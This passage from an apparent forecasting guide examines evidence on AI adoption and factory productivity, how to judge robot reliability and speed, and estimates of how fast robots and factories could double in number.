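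The losses were concentrated in plants at least 25 years old, where the instrumental-variable estimate is a 68 per cent loss in total factor productivity. Older plants that adopted AI had dropped some management routines. In particular, fewer ordinary workers reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues combined this decline with earlier estimates of how such routines affect productivity, and concluded that it explained roughly half of the older plants' loss.

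McElheran and colleagues put the share at one third in their April 2025 version, which seems better than their later figure of one half. They get one half by dividing a loss of 32 per cent by one of 68 per cent, but percentage losses compound, and on a logarithmic scale the share is about 35 per cent. Managers can do something about this loss under either estimate. For example, a plant that installs an AI dashboard can keep the morning meeting at which operators compare yesterday's scrap with the target.

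Companies with several plants recovered part of the loss at their other plants. McElheran and colleagues estimate that a plant's labour productivity was about 40 per cent higher when average AI use at the company's other plants was one standard deviation higher. Suppose a company has ten equal plants and one raises its AI use by one standard deviation. For each of the other nine, average AI use at the rest of the company's plants rises by a ninth of a standard deviation, so its labour productivity rises by about 4 per cent. Together, these gains offset nearly two thirds of the adopting plant's loss of labour productivity.

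McElheran and colleagues suggest that plants benefit from what connected AI systems learn at other sites. A simpler explanation is that the company moved orders from the disrupted plant to its sister plants, which would have raised their output per worker without any learning.

### How long recovery takes

McElheran and colleagues followed the second sample of firms from 2017 to 2021. Firms with one standard deviation more AI use in 2017 had 0.8 per cent higher employment growth and 0.3 per cent higher labour productivity growth over the four years, while employment in the sector fell by 1.5 per cent. McElheran and colleagues also report a gain of roughly 2 per cent among younger plants, but that is their equation's value for a firm about one year old. The next table shows the results of their equations for other ages.

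| Age of firm, years | Productivity difference by 2017, per cent | Extra labour productivity growth 2017–2021, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +3.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 25 | −2.0 | 0.3 |
| 50 | −4.0 | 0.0 |

Firms younger than about 13 years had no early loss on average, which fits the idea that they had fewer old routines to disrupt. A 25-year-old firm, about the average age in the sample, recovered only a sixth of its early loss in the next four years. At that pace a full recovery would take more than twenty years, although the two columns measure slightly different things. Firms that put more emphasis than average on entering new markets lost about 1 per cent instead of 2.5 per cent, perhaps because they could spread the cost of AI over growing sales.

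These figures may overstate the recovery because they cover only firms still in business in 2021. If early losses from AI drove some adopters to close, the survivors grew more than a firm could have expected to when it adopted. McElheran and colleagues also don't know when each firm adopted AI, and their data end in 2022, so they can't say when a typical firm's gains start to exceed its losses.

All the AI in these data predates ChatGPT. Today's agents could reduce the part of the loss that comes from redesign and training. If they did half of that work in the earlier example, measured productivity would fall by 5 per cent instead of 10. But managers who have agents might also try to change more of a plant at once, which would increase the disruption.

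### Whether newer studies find the same loss

Most other studies find either a gain or no clear effect. *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, finds that AI raised labour productivity by 4 per cent. It covers more than 12,000 firms and uses adoption rates among similar American firms as an instrument for adoption in the European Union. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, by Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026), finds higher labour productivity and profits at Italian adopters with at least 50 employees. These firms also employed fewer blue-collar and more white-collar workers, with no clear change in total employment.

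These results conflict with the American findings less than they appear to. Ropele and Tagliabracci report that the European gain came from more capital per worker, which raises labour productivity but not necessarily TFP. McElheran and colleagues likewise found almost no difference in labour productivity between American plants that used AI and similar plants that didn't, until they adjusted for the AI users' extra machinery. The Italian survey also listed cloud computing and robotics as examples of AI, so some of its adopters may have used only technologies that an American plant manager would not have reported as AI. Both European studies also include service firms, which have no production line to disrupt.

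Evidence from Colombian manufacturers is a more direct contradiction. In *Early AI Adoption and Firm Productivity Growth in a Middle-Income Economy*, Duran-Vanegas finds that labour productivity rose by 16 per cent more at AI users than at comparable firms between 2016 and 2019. This is an association, and adopters may have differed from other firms in ways the data missed. But the estimate accounts for firms' earlier productivity, so it is hard to attribute the result to adopters having already been more productive.

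Two other studies found little effect in either direction. The Dais' *Waiting for Takeoff* found no significant link between AI and TFP at Canadian firms one to two years after adoption. *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity* (Siedschlag and Duran, 2025) found small, delayed and short-lived average gains in Ireland. The gains were larger and lasted longer at firms that used AI for particular purposes such as marketing and administration, which again are not factory work.

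The best evidence of a delayed gain comes from large American companies. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) measures AI investment by the number of employees with AI skills. It finds that companies that invested more had faster productivity growth in recent years, but not over the previous decade. *Fact of the Week* (Long, 2026) reports the study's estimate that one standard deviation more growth in a company's share of AI workers was associated with 7.5 percentage points more growth in total factor productivity from 2018 to 2024. *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* (Babina) reports that the gains build gradually over several years.

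Babina and colleagues trace the gains to jobs in which AI specialists build up a firm's own knowledge and systems. The older American plants lost this kind of asset when they dropped their management routines, so the two studies are fairly consistent. But AI also became much better after 2018, which could explain the timing, since firms might have gained from the newer models without any earlier investment.

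Surveys of executives suggest that most firms have seen neither a large loss nor a large gain. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80 per cent of firms in four countries saw no impact from AI over the previous three years. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues asked nearly 750 American finance chiefs and other executives how AI had changed their firms' revenue and employment. The answers imply that AI raised labour productivity by about 0.4 per cent in 2025 in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The executives expected stronger gains in 2026.

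When Baslandze and colleagues asked executives directly about productivity, the average reported gain across all industries was 1.8 per cent, well above what the executives' answers on revenue and employment implied. The researchers think the extra revenue is probably still to come, as the J-curve would predict. Executives who have just paid for AI may also overestimate its benefits.

### Using the J-curve in a forecast

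For an established manufacturer, the evidence supports a forecast between a productivity loss of about 2 per cent and a small gain during the first four or five years. The 44 per cent estimate should not be used to forecast a whole industry. Forecasts for younger firms and new plants can reasonably start with a gain. Any forecast needs a wide range for the date of recovery, because large companies showed substantial gains within six years, while the average manufacturer in the Census data had barely begun to recover after four.

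An industry's average productivity dips less than a single plant's, because plants adopt at different times. Suppose a tenth of all plants adopt each year, and each plant's productivity is 2 per cent below its starting level for four years and 5 per cent above it from then on. The industry average is lowest in year 4, at 0.8 per cent below its starting level. It rises above that level in year 6 and reaches the full 5 per cent gain in year 14. Faster adoption can make the early statistics look worse. If every plant adopted in year 1, the average would fall by the full 2 per cent at once and reach the full gain in year 5.

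A forecast should add the J-curve to a historical lag only if that lag ends before firms have finished adjusting. The 36 years from the first factory motor to the productivity surge already include the time that factories lost to reorganising, so adding the J-curve would count that time twice. The lags that Fink and colleagues measured end earlier, when a technology arrives in a country, so a forecast based on them has to add the years of adjustment.

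## Judging whether a robot can do the job

Inspection cameras and planning software leave people to do the lifting, fitting and carrying. To estimate when robots could take over this work, a forecaster has to judge which jobs robots can do now and which they might do soon. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a February report for the research organisation Epoch AI, provides a good method for this. It covers autonomous robots, which sense their surroundings and decide how to move, and leaves out the far more common factory arms that repeat a programmed motion.

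### Four tests and five stages

Rivière and Denain apply four tests to each task. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed. For speed, they compare the robot with a person. The cost test covers the robot's price and practical limits such as battery life. Transfer is the robot's ability to handle objects, places or tasks outside its specific training.

They then place the task in one of five stages. In *early research*, robots have shown only fragments of the task. At *significant limits in lab*, robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints. A task is *validated in lab* when robots have most of the required skills and perform them fairly reliably in a controlled setting. *Pilot deployment* is real work in a limited area, and *production deployment* is commercial use with proven value.

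| Task | Stage in February 2026 | Reliability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied warehouse items | Production | Over 99% | Close to a person's |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor | Validated in lab | About 95% | About a quarter of a person's |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts, 75% on jeans | A fifth of a person's or less |
| Inserting keys and other small objects | Significant limits in lab | About 52% | A third to a fifth of a person's |
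| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research | No complete attempt | Unknown |

The reliability figures come from different kinds of evidence. The one for warehouse picking comes from interviews with roboticists, who thought it might be as high as 99.9 per cent. The one for parcels comes from a one-hour uncut video by the robot maker Figure. The 52 per cent is an average over difficult household tasks that the company Physical Intelligence attempted, only some of which involved inserting anything.

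Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main bottleneck. A warehouse robot needs less of it because the owner can arrange the building around the robot. At the casting plant, a robot that has learned to fit one bracket is useful only until the carmaker changes the bracket. If it then needs weeks of retraining, a simple machine built for the original bracket would probably have been cheaper and faster.

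Robots typically take three to ten times as long as a person to do a task, but Rivière and Denain think this matters less because a robot can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot that takes three times as long does 6.7 hours of human work, nearly a full shift, but one that takes ten times as long does two hours. Longer hours don't help on a moving line, where parcels keep arriving at the pace of the other workers. A firm would need four of Figure's robots side by side to replace one person there. Walking robots also have to recharge, and the best four-legged ones run for about two hours per charge.

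A slow robot also costs more to use than its price suggests. Rivière and Denain put the price of Figure's humanoid at $130,000. If it worked 6,000 hours a year for five years, it would cost $4.33 an hour before repairs and electricity. If it worked at a quarter of human speed, it would need four hours to do what a person does in one, so that work would cost about $17. If the robot wore out after two years, the same work would cost about $43, which is more than many warehouse workers earn in an hour.

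### What failures do to the saving

Suppose two warehouse robots pick 12,000 items a day between them. At 99 per cent reliability they fail 120 times a day, and at 99.9 per cent they fail 12 times. Somebody has to deal with each failure. Amazon's picking robot, Vulcan, calls for a person when it can't handle an item.

In this hypothetical warehouse, a person takes 12 seconds to pick an item and earns $25 an hour, so the robots replace 40 hours of work a day, worth $1,000. Each failure takes a person five minutes to fix, including walking time.

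| Success per pick | Failures a day | Hours spent fixing them | Labour saved, dollars a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 50 | −250 |
| 99% | 120 | 10 | 750 |
| 99.9% | 12 | 1 | 975 |

At a 95 per cent success rate, the robots create more work than they save. The break-even failure rate is the time a person needs to do the task divided by the time needed to fix a failure. Here that is 12 seconds ÷ 300 seconds, or 4 per cent. If a remote operator could fix each failure in one minute through the robot's cameras, the break-even rate would rise to 20 per cent. But a remote operator may not be able to retrieve a jar that has rolled under a shelf.

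The step from 99 to 99.9 per cent increases the saving much less than it increases the number of robots one person can look after. At 99 per cent, the two robots need help for 10 hours of their 20-hour day. At 99.9 per cent they need it for one hour, so the same person could also look after many others. A warehouse with only two robots would not benefit if it had to keep an attendant on site for all 20 hours, because it would pay $500 a day and save $500 at either level of reliability.

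This calculation assumes that the robot detects its failures. If it puts the wrong item in a box and carries on, the warehouse also pays for a return and may lose a customer. A robot that detects when it needs help can therefore be more useful than one that fails slightly less often but never signals for help.

*Introducing PhAIL* tests four robot models on order picking and reports units per hour and the average time between failures or human assists. These measures are more useful to a buyer than a success rate. In the warehouse example, someone would have to help every ten minutes at 99 per cent reliability and every 100 minutes at 99.9 per cent.

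Small failure rates add up quickly in longer jobs. If a job has 50 steps and any failure ruins it, a robot with a success rate of p per step completes the job with probability p^50. At 95 per cent per step, it completes only 8 per cent of jobs. At 99 per cent it completes 61 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it completes 95 per cent. This is one reason robots can pick parts from a bin commercially but are still far from assembling a wardrobe.

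A robot that can correct its mistakes completes many more jobs. Suppose it succeeds at 99 per cent of steps, notices four out of five failures and retries each of those once. Its success rate per step rises to 99.8 per cent, and it completes 90 per cent of 50-step jobs instead of 61 per cent. Some mistakes, such as stripping a screw or breaking a glass, allow no second try.

### How robot foundation models learn

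Most of the robots in Epoch's harder tasks use a foundation model, which is trained on a large, varied dataset before developers adapt it to particular tasks. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how Google made RT-2, an influential early foundation model for robots, in 2023. Google started with a model already trained on text and images from the internet. Over 17 months, workers used remote controls to guide 13 robots through more than 130,000 kitchen tasks, such as opening a drawer and putting something in it.

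Each recording paired a camera image and an instruction with the movement the worker had commanded, and the model learned to predict the movement from the image and instruction. Its output was a short string of numbers giving the gripper's next position, its angle and how far it should open. After the robot moved a few inches, it took another picture and the model produced the next set of numbers, a cycle that could repeat dozens of times in a simple task.

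The model, of a type developers call a vision-language-action model, used what it had learned from the internet to guide the robot's movements. When researchers told the robot to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, it took the can to her photograph, although she did not appear in any of the robot recordings used to train the model.

Newer models often learn in several stages. Le Fil Robotique's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a model trained on 15,060 hours of movements from 12 types of robot. The model first learns to choose from a fixed set of movements, then learns continuous control, and finally practises on real robots. A person takes over when the robot makes a mistake, and the model learns from both the mistake and the correction.

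Collecting training data by remote control is slow because an hour of work produces at most an hour of recordings. Nvidia's GR00T 2, introduced in November 2026, learned mostly from recordings of people rather than robots. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reports that its training data included 403,000 hours of video filmed from the wearer's point of view, 10,000 hours of people using handheld grippers and only 23,500 hours of remotely controlled robots. A video of someone peeling a carrot contains no motor commands, but GR00T 2 can still learn from it because the model predicts how the scene will change as well as how the robot should move.

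### Why robots trail language models

Robots have far less data to learn from than chatbots do. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. He calls the shortage of comparable robot data the "100,000-year data gap" (interview in The Robot Report, *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots*, 2025). All the human and robot recordings used to train GR00T 2 would take about 50 years to watch without a break.

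Simulation can give robots unlimited practice. It works well for walking and even backflips, but it has worked less well for hands. Whether a plug slides into a socket or jams depends on friction, tiny errors of angle and how much the plastic bends. A simulator that gets any of these slightly wrong may teach a movement that fails on a real robot. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it picks up a glass.

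People also rely heavily on touch. Someone fitting a key into a lock feels it catch and turns it slightly, often without looking. Many robots have only cameras, and their fingers may block the view at the moment of contact. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general language model, controlled a robot arm. The arm put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

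Finally, two robots of the same model have slightly different joints, whereas a copy of a chatbot works exactly like the original. Robots also wear out. Gears loosen and rubber fingertips become smooth, so a robot that could hold a casting in January may drop it in June. Learning by trial and error can also break the robot.

### Results up to late 2026

The largest change since Epoch's assessment ten months ago is that general language models have learned to control robots directly. In July, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reported that such models completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of simulated kitchen tasks when they chose every movement of a robot arm. They did much better when they supervised a model trained for robots.

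By October, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored almost perfectly on several simulated tests, including harder versions of the kitchen tests, though under more generous conditions. Astra could study successful demonstrations beforehand, and in some runs it could make up to ten times the usual number of movements. On one set of two-armed tasks, the extra movements roughly tripled its success rate, to 82 per cent, because it could detect a failed grasp and try again.

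That advantage shrank on real robots. Across eight robot set-ups, Astra was good at picking up objects from a table but struggled with soft materials, precise contact and long tasks. It could no longer keep trying until it succeeded, because a real arm can hit something or reach the end of its range. It often failed to tell whether it had completed a task, so failures are more likely to go unnoticed.

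Newer models have also quickly become better at controlling real robot arms. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports tests by the robotics company XDOF on 16 two-armed tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The average success rate rose from 19.6 per cent with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The success rate for picking up bread with tongs rose from 10 to 90 per cent. The newer model also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. But it took an average of 10 seconds to choose its next movements, and the arms had no sense of touch.

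Specialised robot models react much faster. 易 reports that a fast version of GR00T 2 chooses a movement in about 0.12 seconds. Nvidia also measured transfer, which was rare when Epoch made its assessment. On 50 tasks that the robot had never performed, GR00T 2 succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts without a demonstration. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that one demonstration of each task raised this to 71 per cent, and five to 95 per cent. The five demonstrations took less than three minutes in total.

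For the casting plant, this could matter more than a higher score on a familiar task. If the carmaker changed a bracket, a worker could show the robot the new one during a coffee break. A 95 per cent success rate would still be too low for the warehouse in the earlier example, but it might be enough for a task where a failure takes only seconds to fix.

Robots still do worse in surroundings messier than those they trained in. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a model trained on 50,000 hours of human video and then on robot data. In simulation, it completed 92 per cent of tasks in tidy scenes like those it had practised in, but only 69 per cent in scenes varied at random.

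Household work shows how uneven the new abilities are. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on a simulated humanoid in late November. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. It never failed at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart delivered by a conveyor. But in 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

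Using a robot this way is also expensive. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that on the hardest tasks of one real-robot test, the best language model finishes one in ten, and each finished task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground calculates that if progress continued for a year at the rate seen since September, the model would finish nine in ten, at about three minutes and $12 each. In both cases, the computing comes to more than $200 an hour. Even if the projection is right, the model would have to become much cheaper to run before it could replace a worker.

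Some of Epoch's verdicts would probably be more favorable today. GR00T 2, working with a second model that plans and checks, assembled three kinds of toy, succeeding in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts at each. That is good evidence that robots can now put familiar parts together in a lab. Epoch's furniture test is much harder, because the robot has to use tools to build a product it has never seen, and the product has to be strong enough for normal use. Epoch's test for small objects also requires keys or cards that are new to the robot.

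Results from ordinary workplaces have improved less visibly. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) describes a new test based on ten real jobs, including making milk tea and working as a cashier. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the two strongest public language models, both scored zero on the test's manipulation tasks.

Public figures on robots' paid work usually give output or hours but not how often people had to help. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* reports that Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit has moved more than 100,000 containers for the logistics company GXO, and that Figure's robot worked 1,250 hours, or about 31 forty-hour weeks, at a BMW plant. BMW may have saved most of a job if a technician visited the robot twice a day, but it saved no labour if one stood beside it throughout.

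DYNA Robotics has published more useful numbers. Its robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 per cent passed the quality check. The roughly 22 rejected towels a day across all the clients are easy to refold, but the same error rate would be unacceptable for brake parts.

### Whether more data will be enough

Many developers expect robots to improve as language models did, mainly through larger models and more data. Lee compares RT-2 with GPT-3, the 2020 language model that could do many tasks without separate training for each but took years to become a useful product. GR00T 2 provides some direct evidence. 易 reports that when Nvidia trained it on more human video, its average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50 to 70 per cent. That average includes progress on partly finished tasks, so the share completed may have been lower.

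Goldberg doubts that data alone will be enough. He argued in 2025 that video doesn't capture the exact motions of a person's hands, that simulation hadn't worked for useful manual tasks, and that remote control was too slow. He did not expect humanoids to work as surgeons or butlers within ten years. He favours using ordinary engineering, with physics and explicit models of the surroundings, to make robots good enough to sell. Those robots could then collect data while they work, as Waymo's cars do.

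Part of this argument looks weaker after the 2026 results. Human video improved GR00T 2, and software can now reconstruct a hand's three-dimensional motion from film. Docca also reports that Nvidia's newest simulator can model cables and cloth, and that one company uses it to train a robot to swap network cables. That shows developers consider simulation useful for delicate work, but not how often the trained robot succeeds.

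The size of the data gap also matters less than it first appears. A hundred thousand years is about 876 million hours. Paying people $20 an hour to control robots for that long would cost about $17.5 billion, a large sum but a possible one for the largest technology companies. A fleet of 120,000 robots working 20 hours a day would record as many hours in one year. Most of these recordings would be nearly identical, though, and the millionth hour of parcel sorting would teach a robot very little about wiring a house.

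Robots may also need less new data than Goldberg's comparison suggests, because they can start from the knowledge in language models. GPT-6 Astra could control many kinds of robot without further training. But language models lack some of the knowledge needed to guide a robot's hand. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports a simulated contest between four of them. One recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until it got a hint to hold the handles. All four did worse than a specialised robot model at tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

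Roboticists disagree about whether general models will replace specialised ones. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, quotes Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich, who thinks one large model could handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton replies that Astra reacts too slowly and is too large to run on board, so a robot would still need a small model in case its connection failed. For the next few years, robots seem most likely to use a large model to plan the job and a small one to move the hand. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that such a pairing worked better than Astra alone, although frequent checks by the large model made it expensive.

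Both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts have already missed. Rintamaki, in *The One Nine Thesis*, thought robots could reach human speed and 90 per cent reliability at general manipulation by the end of 2026. With a few weeks left, the best general model succeeds at 41 per cent of XDOF's tasks and pauses for 10 seconds between movements. Goldberg said in September 2025 that no robot could pick up a wine glass. By February 2026, Rivière and Denain had described a Figure robot that moved glasses between a sink, a dishwasher and a cabinet.

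The most important disagreement for an economic forecast is about the last few per cent of reliability. Raising reliability from 50 to 95 per cent cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten, while raising it from 95 to 99.9 per cent cuts it by a factor of fifty. Data may help less with the second step, because the remaining failures tend to involve rare situations that appear only a few times in any collection. Developers of driverless cars spent many years on such cases. A warehouse robot can stop and wait for help more safely than a car on a motorway, so it may be able to start commercial work before many of these cases are solved.

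### Discounting a demonstration video

A short video shows that a robot has succeeded at least once. If a robot succeeds in one attempt out of five, a company that films ten attempts has an 89 per cent chance of recording at least one success. Without demonstrations, GR00T 2 completed 40 of 50 new tasks at least once, but its average success rate was 40 per cent.

Viewers can easily miss that a robot video has been sped up. Rivière and Denain found tidying videos accelerated up to ten times, so a bed that a robot seems to make in one minute may have taken ten. Claims about speed also deserve a check. DYNA's robot folded about 850 napkins in 24 hours, or one every 102 seconds, which Rivière and Denain put at 60 per cent of human speed. That implies a person would need about a minute per napkin, which seems slow unless the folds were elaborate.

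A demonstration video may not show all the help that people gave the robot. In the furniture demonstration that Rivière and Denain describe, a person drove all the screws, and one of the planks had special handles for the robot to grip. In another video, a humanoid watered plants, apparently under remote control. There may also be signs that the robot has practised with the exact objects in the video. Physical Intelligence's robot lined up a key without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on that particular lock.

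Even a published success rate can be based on very few attempts. Nineteen successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 75 per cent. A robot has to succeed about 3,000 times in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts. At the pace of DYNA's napkin robot, that would take three and a half days of uncut video.

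## Estimating how fast robots and factories can be built

Even robots that do a job well have little effect on an economy until there are millions of them, and building that many eventually requires more factories. Forecasters summarise the pace as a doubling time, which is how long a stock, such as the number of robots, takes to double. The number of industrial robots in the world most recently doubled in about seven years. Some researchers think that robots able to build other robots would at first double in number about once a year, and then faster. After ten years, a stock that doubled every year would be almost 400 times as large as one that started at the same size and doubled every seven years.

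### Robots in use today

Most working robots are programmable arms in factories. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, counts them every year. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the stock at 5 million in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots that year, 59 per cent of them in China. The 2024 stock was 4,664,000 (Robotics & Automation News, 2025), so a 9 per cent rise is about 420,000 robots. The other 180,000 or so new robots must have replaced old ones.

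At 9 per cent a year, the robot stock doubles in eight years. IFR expects annual installations to grow from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7 per cent a year, so it does not expect AI to cause a boom in factory robot arms soon. But demand can make the stock grow much faster. China Daily (2025) reports that China's stock doubled in three years, from 1 million in 2021 to 2 million in 2024, without robots that could build each other.

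Humanoids are far rarer, but their number is growing much faster. Installations reached 16,000 in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Suppliers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint figures in ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). With a few thousand from earlier years and some from the current quarter, the world has roughly 60,000 humanoids. Their number about tripled between January and September, doubling every five or six months.

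The counts depend heavily on what qualifies as a humanoid. For the first half of 2026, TechNode (2026) gives 19,100 and Counterpoint Research (2026) more than 22,000, while ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites a Chinese industry alliance that counted over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan counted 36,000, but EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) reports that this total included small, wheeled and pre-programmed models, and that only 6,000 were full-size humanoids that ran on AI.

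Few of these machines work in physical production. Counterpoint Research finds that more than 60 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half were used for entertainment, research and collecting training data. Another 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to logistics, about 4,000 robots in total. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70 per cent, though "commercial" may cover robots that greet shoppers or perform for a fee.

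Tesla plans to make humanoid robots in the numbers that carmakers make cars. In October 2026 it announced that it had started producing its Optimus robot on a high-volume line in Fremont, California, but it did not publish an output figure. Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026) reports that Tesla designed the line for a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. Elon Musk said it would take at least a year to reach that rate. By December he expected large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026).

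*报道：特斯拉Optimus机器人产能已提升10倍，目标年底周产千台* (卜) reports that in August Tesla was making several hundred robots a week and aiming for more than 1,000 by the end of the year. If Tesla meets that goal, output would still have to double about every twelve weeks to reach 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. Carmakers have raised output that fast on new lines, but usually with a finished design. Tesla is still changing the robot's hands and gears, and Musk has missed a date for showing the new version.

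### The argument for an industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes the best-known case for much faster growth. Its central idea is a feedback loop that starts once robots can do all the physical work of making robots and factories. Each new robot can then help build more, so a shortage of workers no longer limits growth. Today's robots are far from doing all that work, so the loop has not begun.

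Forethought expects physical growth to start later than rapid progress in AI, partly because robots have much less data to learn from. It also expects physical growth to be slower. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, while Forethought guesses that robot technology takes one to four years to double. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as it trains it, but would need years to make millions of copies of a perfect robot.

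In the first of three stages, AI directs human workers. A warehouse worker or an electrician might wear a camera and an earpiece, and software would monitor the work and suggest the next step. It could also plan work across the whole site so that crews don't arrive before their materials. This stage needs no new machines except phones and cameras, so it could raise physical output before capable robots exist.

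Forethought estimates that this stage could increase physical output about tenfold. It assumes that AI makes workers twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. It then multiplies by three for better-run organisations, since the top firms are about three times as productive as the average, and by two for office workers who move to manual jobs. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10.

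Multiplying the factors counts some gains twice, since the top firms are productive partly because they employ very good workers. Those firms also tend to have better machines and products, which advice through an earpiece can't supply. More importantly, the calculation leaves out equipment. At the casting plant, twice as many operators with twice the skill would still have to wait for the metal to cool.

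The constant-elasticity production function shows roughly how much equipment matters. Suppose machines and workers each account for half of spending on physical work, and σ is 0.3. With the same machines, doubling both the number of workers and their productivity would quadruple labour but raise output by only 32 per cent. If every firm also became three times as productive, output would be about 4 times today's level, compared with 12 times if it rose in proportion to labour. At σ = 0.5 it would be 4.8 times. Even a fourfold rise in the level of output would be enormous, but most of it comes from the assumed threefold improvement in firms. The American plants that adopted AI before 2021 showed nothing close to that improvement, although their AI was much weaker.

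In Forethought's second stage, AI-directed robots replace human manual workers, and whole networks of factories can reproduce themselves. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought takes days or weeks as an upper bound on how fast machines could eventually multiply. That seems a fair illustration of what physics permits, but it doesn't help predict when such machines will arrive. Animals also get most of their materials directly from food, while a robot's motors need refined metals from a long chain of suppliers.

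### Two estimates of the first doubling time

A forecast for the next few decades depends more on how fast the number of robots would double at the start. Forethought estimates this in two ways, both assuming present-day machinery and unlimited AI to run it.

One estimate comes from the value of factories. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year, and all of that value takes the form of new factories, capital doubles in a year. For American manufacturing in 2022, Forethought gives value added of $2.6 billion and capital of $5.4 billion. It must mean trillions, since official statistics put American GDP at about $26 trillion that year and manufacturing makes up roughly a tenth of it. The slip does not affect the ratio, and 5.4 ÷ 2.6 gives a doubling time of 2.1 years. (The essay's summary table prints the fraction upside down, but its worked example has it the right way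 up.)

Forethought then makes three adjustments. Labour takes about half of the value, which would lengthen the doubling time to 4.2 years if robots cost as much as the workers they replaced. Doubling factories' hours by running them day and night would produce more from the same buildings and bring the doubling time back to 2.1 years. Better management by AI might then speed up production two to four times, reducing the doubling time to between six months and a year. The conclusion that robots could double within a year therefore depends on a large gain from AI management that nobody has yet measured in a factory.

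The ratio also covers only manufacturers' own capital. Factories depend on mines, power stations, railways and ports, which an expanding robot economy would also have to enlarge. A rich economy typically has total capital worth about three times its annual output. Using that ratio, the starting figure would be three years instead of two, although the total includes houses, which a robot economy wouldn't need.

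The other estimate comes from wages. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot works three times as many hours as an average worker and is twice as productive per hour, which makes its work worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, its work covers that cost in five months.

Forethought lengthens this estimate because the price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it. A factory that lasts ten years normally spreads its cost over ten years of robots. If the number of robots has to double in two years, the robots must pay for the new factory in two years, so the charge is five times as high. Suppose factory costs make up a fifth of the $100,000. The doubling time D, in years, then satisfies

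80,000 + 20,000 × 10/D = 240,000 × D,

which gives 1.1 years. If factory costs made up half the price, it would be 1.6 years. Forethought arrives at one to two years by a looser argument, and then at a year or less because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are in the robot's price.

This estimate depends heavily on how well the robot works. At a quarter of human speed, a robot that runs 20 hours a day does about as much work in a year as one full-time worker. That work is worth roughly $40,000, so the robot takes two and a half years to pay for itself, not counting the cost of a new factory or of fixing its mistakes.

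Forethought's main text concludes that robots would at first double in about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". The longer figure is better supported. According to the appendix, solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years while demand was high. Manufacturers achieved that with real supply chains and without robots that could build each other.

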